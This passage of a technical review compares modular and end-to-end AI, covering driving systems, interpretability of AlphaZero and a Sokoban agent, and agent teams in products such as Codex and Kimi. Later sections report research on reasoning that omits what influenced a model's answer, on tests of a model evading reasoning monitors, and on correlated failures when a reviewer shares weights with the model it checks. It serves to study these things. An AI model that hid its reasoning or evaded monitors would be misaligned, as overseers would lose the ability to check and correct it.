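where β sets the importance of planning. The network still outputs boxes around other vehicles and a cost for each candidate path, so an engineer can see whether the car missed a cyclist or noticed the cyclist and chose badly.

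Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, compares ten published driving systems from 1989 to 2023 (two modular, six end-to-end and two mixed) and finds that no design is best everywhere. In one of the few direct comparisons, Uber's planner outperformed separately built modules on the company's own data. The systems were otherwise evaluated on different tests, so Kapse warns against comparing their scores. Only one of the ten, Baidu's modular Apollo, counts as a certified production system. That fits Kapse's view that regulators' demands for traceable decisions favour modular designs, but the newest system covered was published three years before the review.

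Kapse also proposes 12 yes-or-no questions for choosing a design, on topics such as safety certification, data and the need to update components separately. The answers matched the real design in four cases and partly matched it in three. This is weak support, since Kapse wrote the questions with the strengths of each design in mind. The mismatches were ALVINN, whose small network steered a van in 1989, and NVIDIA's PilotNet of 2016. The answers indicated a modular design for both, but these were research demonstrations whose builders had no regulator to satisfy.

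Five of the six end-to-end systems learned by imitating recorded driving, so they provide evidence about end-to-end training but little about RL. The sixth, Roach, learned by RL in a simulator, where it received an accurate map of the surrounding traffic instead of camera images. Researchers have mostly used it as a teacher for networks that take camera images as input. RL thus produces the driving skill in a simplified setting, and imitation transfers it to networks that have to work with real sensor data.

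By the companies' own accounts, the designs are converging. In December 2025 Waymo described a large model whose parts exchange learned codes and can train together. The model also produces readable descriptions of objects and roads, and a separate layer in the car checks the planned path. Tesla presents its system as a single network that turns camera images into steering and acceleration, but its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said in October 2025 that the network can also output a 3D picture of the scene for engineers to inspect. Wayve, a British company, calls its driving system end-to-end and sells carmakers one general model to adapt to their vehicles. The three companies use different sensors and operate under different conditions, so we can't tell from their safety records which design drives better.

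### A single policy for a space mission

A spaceflight example is closer to end-to-end deep RL, though it was only run in simulation. Catching a dead satellite normally takes separate controllers for approaching it, gripping it and stopping its spin, with hand-designed switches between them. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning...* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) describes one small network trained to do all three. After about 50 minutes of training on a desktop computer, the network succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 trials without being given the target's mass.

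The network also worked in some conditions that were absent from its training. After training only on cubes, it caught cylinders in 99.2% of trials, and it did as well as before with targets several times heavier than any in training. But success fell to 79.8% when the researchers raised the limit on each component of the spin to 2.6 times its training value. Shah had conceded that structured systems would handle unfamiliar conditions better. This experiment can't test that claim, because the researchers did not run the older controllers on the same trials. They considered a numerical comparison meaningless, since the published controllers assume different spacecraft and define success differently.

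People still divided the mission into phases, but they did it during training. The researchers designed a number, called a gate, that changes smoothly with the distance to the target. Far from the target, the gate keeps the robot's arms still, and the robot earns rewards for getting closer. Near the target, the gate frees the arms, and the robot earns rewards for a proper grip. When the researchers removed the gate from both the rewards and the arm commands, success fell to 54.6%. Removing it from only one did much less harm.

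The limits on how fast the spacecraft may drift mattered even more. The researchers had set a loose limit for the whole mission and a strict one that applied only after contact. When they replaced both with a single limit that tightened on contact, the success rate dropped to 23.8%. Training had scaled that limit to the large movements of the approach, so small movements during the capture hardly counted as violations. To find and fix this, the researchers had to analyze the task phase by phase, which end-to-end training is supposed to make unnecessary. The finished network still has no separate gripping controller that an engineer could replace.

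### Where the frontier has moved

The moving-frontier prediction is that integrated systems take over each task in turn while people use structure to attempt harder ones. Mathematics fits this well. Olympiad problems needed specialised systems in 2024 but only a single general model in 2025, and work on a far harder problem then used a proof checker again. Programming fits less well. General models did without much of the machinery built for the 2024 contest, but two years later a model adapted to the contest and run inside a hand-designed loop outscored every human contestant.

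One reason may be that "structure" covers two kinds of help. Some of it handles steps the model can't yet do reliably, such as splitting a problem into subtasks or planning a search. A better model can learn to do these itself, and in these cases it often has. The rest supplies something from outside the model, such as a contest judge's score, a web page published after training ended, or Lean's check of a proof. More training can teach a model to use these well, but it can't make the model an independent check on itself. Shah's argument gives good reason to expect the first kind to disappear from any given task, but much less reason to expect the second to.

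Properly testing whether structure helps less as models improve would take at least four runs on each task, with a weaker and a stronger model, each with and without the same structure. OpenAI's paper on programming contests doesn't include a run of the stronger model with the old strategy. Ficek and colleagues come closer, but their two trained models scored 291 and 304 points with a single attempt, which is too small a difference to answer the question. The test would need models with a wider range of ability, and every run would need the same number of attempts so that the effect of extra attempts isn't mistaken for a benefit of structure.

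## What is found inside networks trained end to end

When engineers train one network to do a whole task, they no longer specify how to divide the task, but training may create divisions anyway, as Drexler allowed. Researchers have since looked inside trained networks for parts that do distinct jobs and for internal codes that people can understand. A network can have one without the other, since a part may do a distinct job that nobody knows how to describe.

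### How researchers look for parts

The most direct way to look for specialized parts in a network is to silence some of its units (each unit computes one number from the numbers it receives) and see which tasks fail. If only one task fails, that is weak evidence of specialization, because that task may just be harder. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which removing one group of units impairs task A but not task B, and removing another group does the reverse.

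Another method looks only at the connections. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, divided networks into 12 groups of units, choosing groups with strong connections inside and weak ones outside. They scored each division by

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)}$$

where *W* is the total strength of the connections leaving group *X*<sub>i</sub>, and vol adds up the strengths of all the connections at each of its units. A low score means well-separated groups. If the connections ignored the groups, each of 12 equal groups would send about 11/12 of its connection strength outside, for a score of 11. Before training, one set of networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4. Filan and colleagues also compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer, since a few very large weights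 can produce clusters by chance.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that units often only pass signals along, while the weights perform the computation. They freeze a trained network's weights and learn a mask that keeps or deletes each one. They train the mask for good performance on one chosen skill, with a penalty for each weight kept, so the remaining weights are roughly those the skill needs. Deleting those weights instead tests whether the network can still perform its other skills.

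### Parts that nobody designed

In 2019 Yang and colleagues trained single recurrent networks on 20 cognitive tasks. According to *Harnessing behavioral diversity to understand circuits for cognition* (2019), the units formed clusters tuned to different cognitive processes. When the networks learned the tasks one after another, many more units served a mixture of tasks. The units' specialisation therefore depended on how the training was organised as well as on the tasks.

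It also depended on a small design choice, the function that turns a unit's input into its output. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, retrained such networks on 11 of the tasks with two of these functions, softplus and tanh. They then compared a task that requires responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus with one that requires judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In the softplus network, 74% of units specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh network. They also removed specialised units and scored the double dissociation with an index that rises when the damage is selective and falls when it spreads. The index was 0.59 for the softplus network and 0.00 for the tanh network, which seemed to have no separate parts.

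But two computations can be separate even when they use the same units. Suppose two units have activities 3 and 1. Task A uses their sum, 4, and task B uses their difference, 2. Silencing the first unit changes the sum to 1 and the difference to −1, so both tasks fail. If researchers instead subtract the units' average activity, 2, from each unit, the activities become 1 and −1. The sum is now 0 but the difference is still 2, so task A fails and task B is unharmed.

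Saha and colleagues searched for such combinations of units and tested them on new data. The tanh network's score rose from 0.00 to 0.37 when they allowed only rotations, which keep the combinations at right angles to one another, and to 0.47 when they dropped that restriction. The network therefore had separable computations that the earlier method had missed. They were still less separate than in the softplus network, which scored 0.73 and 0.70 on the same two tests. The search also requires somebody to name the two tasks and supply examples of each, so it can only confirm a division that somebody already suspects.

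Researchers found similar separations in pretrained vision models, between what a picture shows and its artistic style, and in language models, between grammar and meaning. Much of this evidence comes from retrieval. For example, sentences close together in the "meaning" part of a language model's activity tended to be paraphrases. This shows that the information is separate, but damaging parts of the network gives stronger evidence about how the model uses it.

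Results are more mixed when networks are clustered by their connections. Filan and colleagues found that large image-recognition networks were reliably more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. A mid-sized network trained on small colour photographs usually was not, unless the researchers used certain training methods and pruned most of its weights. An earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Networks trained to add two handwritten digits shown side by side, a task where it helps to read each half separately, were more clustered relative to shuffled copies than networks shown two examples of the same digit.

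Clusters of strongly connected neurons do not necessarily have distinct functions. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore tested whether the clusters mattered to performance and responded to consistent features of the input. Some did both, including some identified from the weights alone.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks reuse a part when they need the same skill twice. The networks received four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and had to output *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. After the researchers deleted the weights needed for the first sum, a recurrent network got 2% of first sums right and 100% of second sums, which showed that it had learned addition twice. In another experiment, addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, and the network shared more weights near the inputs and outputs than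 in the middle. Sharing depended mostly on where the numbers entered and left the network, not on whether the operations were alike.

This complicates Ngo's argument that a single system avoids building the same faculty several times. A single network may also duplicate it, because reusing a part requires learning to route information to it, and ordinary networks have to learn the routing and the calculation in the same weights. However, these networks were tiny and had spare capacity. A large network that has to fit in thousands of skills may be under more pressure to reuse parts.

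Mixture-of-experts models are built with separate parts, called experts, and training determines what each one does. When the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral language model in 2024, it found little specialisation by subject. Papers on biology and philosophy went to much the same experts, so deleting one expert would not remove the model's knowledge of biology. Features such as the indentation of computer code had a clearer influence on which experts were used.

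### How little reinforcement learning changes

None of the networks discussed so far were trained with RL. Researchers can compare a language model's weights before and after RL. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten published models and found that RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights effectively unchanged. The figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero was 86%. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

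Mukherjee and colleagues found the changes scattered through nearly every layer, not concentrated in a compact new part that an engineer could study or remove. The changes in each layer were about as varied as mathematically possible. When the researchers repeated the training and let only the weights that had changed the first time change again, they got almost the same model. Which weights change is partly predictable. Two runs that differed only in their random starting conditions shared about 60% of their changed weights, against 37% expected by chance. The changed weights are also numerous, since 14% of R1-Zero's 671 billion weights is about 94 billion.

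Much of the apparent lack of change in the weights comes from rounding. Developers usually run these models in a number format called BF16, which cannot represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that RL training produces updates for about 99% of weights at every step, but that rounding erases about 99% of those updates. For example, a weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its rounded value changes. At a typical RL step size of 0.000003, that takes about 26 steps in the same direction. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which the small changes accumulate, and *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that few weights stay fixed in that copy.

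RL leaves more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does, even by a measure designed to allow for rounding. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Part of this difference probably comes from step size, since RL becomes unstable with the larger steps that fine-tuning allows. The number of changed weights also grows as RL continues, according to *Sparsity Curse* (2026), so heavier RL may leave less of the pretrained model untouched.

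These results fit the evidence that pretrained models have broad abilities before RL begins. If RL makes small adjustments throughout a network that was already hard to interpret, most of the network's opacity also predates RL.

### Why a specialised part is not yet a component

Drexler wanted parts that an engineer could name, test alone, restrict and replace. A company might want a model to know no organic chemistry. If researchers find a group of weights whose removal makes the model fail chemistry tests, the company can delete the group and test the result. This is useful, but the group has no defined inputs and outputs, so nobody can test it outside the model or replace it with a better one. Answers to cooking questions may also depend on some of those weights, and the company would learn this only by testing the model on cooking.

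The difficulty is greater when a part of the network matches no task that people have a name for. Suppose one cluster compares quantities that change over time. It may help with chemistry, share prices and cricket scores. The network is still modular, but the cluster does not match the restriction the company wants to enforce. Damage experiments can show what a part does only on the tests people think to run, and a rule about access needs a stronger guarantee.

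Developers could instead encourage more convenient divisions during training. Filan and colleagues added a penalty for poorly separated groups of neurons when training a small digit-reading network, and the network became more clustered with little loss of accuracy. But the penalty doesn't specify what the groups should do.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a good test of opacity because it learned chess without human games, so any concepts people recognise in its network can't come from imitating people. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested the network for a wide range of human concepts, from holding both bishops to king safety.

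Researchers studied AlphaZero's network using probes, which are simple formulas for predicting a concept from the network's internal activity. Each layer of the network produces 16,384 numbers for a position. A probe multiplies a small selection of them by fixed coefficients and adds the results. If it predicts king safety much better from a middle layer than from the raw board, the network has probably done part of the calculation by that layer. The probe needs to be simple because a powerful one could learn chess by itself.

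Many chess concepts became predictable from the network's activations after about 32,000 of the million training steps, around when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. A probe of the tenth layer accounted for more than 75% of the variation in the overall score that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, gives a position. Another probe could predict whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move, so the network calculates at least one move ahead before AlphaZero's separate search begins.

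Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard or impossible to recover. McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe favoured White too much, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish accounts for such captures through its search rather than in this score, while AlphaZero's network apparently accounts for them immediately.

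As McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, probes show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. A probe for king safety might also be detecting something else that tends to accompany a safe king.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior lines from the same position, and looked for a direction *v* in the network's activity that distinguished them:

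$$\min_v\|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every move } t$$

Here *z*<sup>+</sup> is the network's activity along the preferred line and *z*<sup>−</sup> its activity along an inferior one. Minimising the first expression keeps most of the numbers in *v* at zero. To filter the candidates, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept and checked whether it improved on new ones. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not explain them better than human games did.

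Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tested the remaining concepts. Each tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and 24 of 51 afterward, and all four improved. In one example, AlphaZero withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board, although most players would press an attack on the enemy king.

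The study was small and had no comparison group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles at random, or the lesson may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reports a causal test inside the network, in which strengthening a concept's direction in AlphaZero's activity improved its play on puzzles that called for that concept.

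The grandmasters could use the new concepts better than anyone could describe them. Schut and colleagues say labelling the concepts risks oversimplifying them, and their own label for the queen manoeuvre is roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". People can learn something from a network without being able to write the specification an engineer would need.

### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

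AlphaZero's developers wrote its search by hand, but RL seems to have produced a search in an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid and cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent with no built-in model of the game and no search code. Agents of this type still solve Sokoban puzzles better than MuZero, which has a search.

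Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would track, for each square, the direction from which it will next step there and the direction in which it will next push a box away. Probes recovered both from the network's activity. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, its plans improved.

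To test whether the agent acted on these plans, the researchers built 200 puzzles in which it could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 more in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. The researchers then changed its internal activity, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength.

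| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | With random patterns | Box goes the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with the random patterns varied widely, but the recovered patterns did better in every comparison. This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the researchers changed the plan and the agent carried out the new one.

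*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a similar network. Certain channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board, store future moves. The weights between these channels extend a route one square at a time and encode how each move changes a position. These weights are therefore part of the kind of learned game model that Richens and colleagues proved a general agent must have. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so another route can emerge.

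Researchers could thus identify and interpret parts of the Sokoban network. But those parts are stages of one activity, like the three networks in DreamerV3, so they don't show whether RL would keep driving and conversation separate. The network was also unusually easy to study. It keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, so the researchers knew where to look, and they could guess in advance what a plan would contain. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in another simple game and another network design, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

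### What written reasoning shows

Language models write out much of their reasoning, so an overseer can read some of it without probes. How much the text reveals depends partly on whether the model needs it to solve the problem. In Ran-Milo and colleagues' chain-following task, the model had to do the calculation in the text. On an easier question, a model may do the decisive step internally, as the Sokoban agent does, and leave it out of the text.

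In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions to test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning usually did not mention it. Written reasoning is still useful evidence about what a model is doing, particularly on long and difficult tasks, but a harmless-looking explanation doesn't establish that nothing else influenced the answer.

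RL can lead a model to write longer solutions, as it did with R1-Zero, which gives an overseer more to read. But a reward for the final answer does not encourage the model to write clearly for people. To stop the mixing of languages, DeepSeek later rewarded the model for keeping to one, which slightly reduced performance. In Anthropic's experiments, RL on final answers at first made models more likely to acknowledge the hints, but the improvement soon levelled off, with most hints still unmentioned. Text can also be readable without being faithful. Developers can easily reward readability, but checking faithfulness requires some independent knowledge of how the model reached its answer.

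### Whether the method or the tools are to blame

Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, argue that end-to-end training itself makes networks opaque. Because training adjusts all parts of a network together against one measure of error, each part comes to depend on the details of the others, and a change in one place can have effects anywhere. They see this as a design constraint that better engineering cannot simply fix. They propose placing checkpoints, which they call symbolic seams, between separately learned components. Data crossing a seam has a declared format, the seam checks it against a current list of rules, and the system records the result. If a company changes its approval policy, it edits the list and retests that seam, without retraining a model.

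Saha and colleagues provide the best evidence that the tools are at fault when a network appears to have no parts. They found no parts in their tanh network when they examined single units, but found clear parts when they examined combinations of units in the same network. The Sokoban agent also looked like a black box until researchers looked for the right information about each square.

Each side has a good case about a different problem. Better tools can show what a network represents, and sometimes how it calculates, so the failure of current methods doesn't prove that a network is unreadable. But being able to read a network doesn't make its parts easier to change separately. Taufeeque and colleagues can identify the channels that hold a plan, yet a programmer still couldn't replace those channels with a better planner and expect the rest of the network to work. Schuler and colleagues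 base their case on software engineering and ran no experiments on trained networks, but the experimental evidence mostly supports them on this point.

The tools also need much more development. The Sokoban network has 2,048 numbers in the main memory of each layer, and centuries of chess theory give researchers a list of concepts to look for in AlphaZero. A large language model is much bigger, and no comparable list exists for everything it can do. Schut and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Google DeepMind, write that interpretability "remains an open challenge", especially for intricate concepts.

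Little of this points to RL as the cause. The mechanism that Schuler and colleagues describe needs only a single measure of error, and networks trained on correct answers or recorded text are also hard to interpret. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) probed a language-model-style chess network with 270 million weights. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to 50–65%. The network's size and strength suggest it is one that DeepMind trained on Stockfish's evaluations, without RL. McGrath and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in AlphaZero, where some concepts, such as threats, were easiest to recover from early layers and harder to recover from later ones.

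RL may still make networks harder to interpret. Training on people's examples pushes a network somewhat toward representing the distinctions people make, while a network trained only on reward will keep whatever distinctions help it win, including some that grandmasters lack. Researchers could measure this effect by training the same network on the same game twice, once by self-play and once on human games, stopping both runs at equal strength, and applying the same probes and damage tests to each.

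## General models and agent teams in use

A company can build a product from several networks, or from several copies of one, even though nobody can yet split a trained network into replaceable components. Since 2025, OpenAI has merged specialised models into a few general ones, and has also divided the work of those models among copies, cheaper models, tools and automatic checkers.

### A coding model absorbed into the main one

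In early 2026 OpenAI still had a separate model for programming. Codex, its agent for writing and testing software, used GPT-5.3-Codex, and there was no general "Thinking" model of the same generation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro*. In March OpenAI released GPT-5.4, which *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes as the company's first mainline reasoning model to include the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. It was available in ChatGPT, Codex and the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. All scores in the table are percentages.

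| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing software) | 56.8 | 57.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 77.3 | 75.1 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 77.3 | 82.7 |
| GDPval (professional work) | 70.9 | 83.0 |

GDPval covers 44 occupations, and the score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work was at least as good as a professional's. The merged model gained most on GDPval, gained slightly on one programming test and lost about two points on the other. GPT-5.4 was also newer, so we can't tell from these scores how much merging hurt its performance. A specialist trained with the same effort on programming alone might have scored higher on both programming tests. OpenAI evidently thought one model was good enough for both jobs, but did not explain in the announcement how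 it had merged the models. It may have used DeepSeek's method of distilling specialists into a single model.

By September 2026 the range was much wider. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a single model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, writes software and drafts slides. The same model helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous bound of 240. This is the kind of breadth Drexler's question is about, since one named model does tasks that have very little in common. But OpenAI credits its investments in pretraining, RL and alignment together, and gives no separate figure for RL's contribution.

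### Dividing the work again

A product can look more unified to its users while becoming more divided internally. GPT-5, launched in August 2025, replaced GPT-4o and several reasoning models as ChatGPT's default. According to 9to5Mac, its defining feature was automatic routing, which sent each request to either a quick answer or deeper reasoning, so users no longer had to choose a model. OpenAI continued to keep separate models. When it released GPT-5.4, it expected its Instant and Thinking models to develop at different speeds.

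Small models do routine parts of larger jobs. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano on APIs* describes how Codex can give tasks such as searching a codebase or reviewing files to GPT-5.4 mini, which uses 30% as much of a customer's quota as the full model. This is close to the structure Drexler expected, except that mini is a smaller general model rather than a program that can only search code.

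Tools are more separate from the model. A company may connect an agent to thousands of outside functions, such as a calendar or a payments database, and OpenAI's earlier models had to read every function's description before starting work. GPT-5.4 instead gets a short list and looks up a full description when it needs one. OpenAI reports that on 250 tasks with 36 sets of tools connected, this cut token use by 47% with no loss of accuracy. Drexler had suggested that software could automatically match new tasks to suitable services, and in this case the general model does the matching.

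Checkers have a different purpose, which is to stop the model from doing something. In Codex, a component called Auto-review can reject an agent's proposed action. OpenAI tested it on computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Auto-review cut the rate of unsafe outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and from 2.4% to 1.8% with GPT-6 Astra. Better training had removed most of the failures that the checker used to catch, much as better models have made some hand-designed contest strategies unnecessary. The checker still caught some of the remaining failures, and for Astra OpenAI also added classifiers that read the model's reasoning and actions and can halt its work.

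Those classifiers depend on how much of the reasoning the model writes down. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. It says this is partly because Astra can solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. But moving work inside the network makes monitoring harder, and adding an outside checker doesn't fully make up for that.

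Finally, developers can assign roles to a team of agents. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announces that other companies can use the software that runs Codex. This software manages what each agent remembers, gives it tools and coordinates its subagents. A lead agent might ask one subagent to find where a program handles passwords and another to run the tests, then use their reports to write the change. The subagents may all run on the same model and differ only in the instructions, files and permissions they receive.

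### A model trained to direct other agents

In most such teams, engineers write the instructions for dividing the work. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, instead used RL to train a model to divide the work itself. The model, Kimi K2.5, was released in January 2026 and can create up to 100 subagents that work on one job at the same time. Moonshot calls this an agent swarm.

During training, the lead agent decides when to create a subagent and what to ask it to do. Only the lead agent learns. The subagents run on a fixed earlier version of the same model, and the lead agent treats their reports as observations, like web search results. Moonshot's technical report gives the credit assignment problem as the reason for keeping the subagents fixed. The same problem leads most developers of research agents to train only the planner.

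The reward has three parts:

$$r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{result}}$$

The last part scores the final result. Moonshot added *r*<sub>parallel</sub>, a reward for creating subagents, because the lead agent otherwise tended to do all the work itself. That reward alone would encourage it to create unnecessary subagents, so *r*<sub>finish</sub> rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The coefficients on these two rewards, λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub>, shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

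Moonshot also limited how long a job could take, counting only the slowest subagent at each stage:

$$\text{critical steps}=\sum_t\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

Here *S*<sub>main</sub> is the number of steps the lead agent takes in stage *t*, and *S*<sub>sub,i</sub> is the number subagent *i* takes. If the lead agent takes two steps and three subagents take ten, six and four, the stage counts as 12 steps, although the agents took 22 in all. Splitting the work evenly reduces this count, but merely creating idle subagents does not. Moonshot reported finishing some jobs up to 4.5 times faster than with a single agent.

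The gain in accuracy was less clear. On BrowseComp, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% as a swarm, but a single agent that periodically cleared old material from its memory scored 74.9%. Most of the swarm's improvement may therefore come from keeping each agent's memory uncluttered, which a team does as a side effect.

Drexler forecast that RL would supply managerial skills, such as choosing which component should handle a request, and this is a direct example. Ngo's guess also holds up, because the manager is a broad language model. Drexler did not foresee that the manager and the models it directs would be versions of one network, with roles created for each job and dropped afterwards.

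When training rewarded only the final result, the lead agent drifted towards working alone, and people had to add a reward for delegating to get a team. A lead agent with no practice at delegating does it badly at first, so its early attempts earn less reward and training discourages them before they can improve. The drift therefore doesn't show that a single agent was the better design.

### How the 2019 forecasts have fared

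Drexler reviewed his own report in 2023, a few months after GPT-4 appeared. He conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a single system only hides the complexity of its many tasks, because they showed that one system could have a wide range of abilities. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single technology was translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions.

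Drexler thought the rest of the framework had survived, because developers were adapting general models to particular jobs through fine-tuning, RL and instructions. In his view, general ability makes specialisation easier. A firm that wants a contract reviewer can start with a model that already reads well instead of building one from nothing. He also noted that RL systems benefited from broad pretraining but remained specialised in their practical uses. That was a fair description in 2023, but it no longer fits models such as GPT-6 Astra, whose makers use RL in building a system for many kinds of work.

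His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* makes the stronger claim that systems with many components "have become dominant". For outside support, it cites a February 2024 post from Berkeley AI Research, which says only that such systems "increasingly" obtain the best results. Codex is certainly such a system, but so is any chatbot with a search engine. If a model plus one tool qualifies, almost every product does, and the claim is little help in judging whether the abilities are in separate components. Most of Codex's ability to program is in its general models.

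Barnett proposed updating Drexler's framework around foundation models, but still credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system acting as a unit. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, disputed this in the discussion that followed. He argued that every copy of GPT-4 had the same weights and knowledge, that an upgrade changed them all together, and that there were no factions and very little modularity. He thought that in the sense that mattered there were only a handful of AIs, made by about three large companies, and that things were moving further from Drexler's picture.

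Barnett agreed that GPT-4 was less modular than Drexler had led readers to expect. But he argued that it was still a bounded service, because it answered requests and did not coordinate with its copies to pursue plans of its own. He added that offices divide their work even though a human assistant can be a generalist. Kokotajlo replied that if the copies ever acted on long-term goals, they would probably act as one, since only their prompts would differ. He said that millions of differently trained models with different owners would look more like Drexler's forecast, and he saw signs of that only among smaller models. They discussed turning the disagreement into a bet, but much of the disagreement was about what to count.

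### Four ways to count the systems in Codex

AI systems can be counted by distinct sets of weights, running copies, roles or owners. Barnett counted copies, which are very numerous, while Kokotajlo counted sets of weights and owners, which are few. Drexler's services are closest to roles. The table gives all four counts for Codex in late 2026.

| Thing counted | What makes two of them distinct | Codex in late 2026 |
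|---|---|---|
| Weights | A different trained network | Two main models, Astra and Sol, plus classifiers |
| Running copies | A separate session with its own memory | No published number, but probably very many |
| Roles | Different instructions, tools and permissions | Lead agent, subagents, reviewer and monitors, plus any roles customers add |
| Owners | A different organisation in control | OpenAI owns the models, and many customers direct the agents |

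OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* names two models, but one name may cover more than one set of weights. OpenAI said in a footnote to the GPT-6 Astra announcement that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode differed slightly from the one in Codex, but did not say how. The classifiers also make the total number of networks uncertain, as does Auto-review, which could run on its own network or on one of the main models.

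Copies of a model are even harder to count. OpenAI says millions of people use Codex and ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks. If 10,000 of them each had a lead agent and four subagents running at once, there would be 50,000 sessions. But a data centre can serve many sessions from one loaded set of weights, so there would be far fewer copies in memory.

An agent and the model it runs on can also have different owners. Cognition, a software company, uses GPT-6 Astra in its programming agent, Devin. Cognition decides what Devin does, but it can't retrain the model. Similarly, 9to5Mac reported that Siri's handoffs and Apple's writing tools changed together when Apple moved its ChatGPT features from GPT-4o to GPT-5. A single change of model weights updated several services with different roles.

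Whether two agents count as one system or two depends on the risk. Suppose a model overlooks a certain kind of security flaw in 5% of programs. If a second model with the same error rate reviews the work and its errors are independent, the flaw survives in 0.25% of programs. But a reviewer with the same weights as the first model may overlook the same flaws. If it misses half of those the first copy missed, the flaw survives in 2.5% of programs, ten times as many. For this risk, the two agents are much closer to one system than to two, even if they have different roles. A commenter in the Barnett discussion therefore wanted the checker to use a different developer's model.

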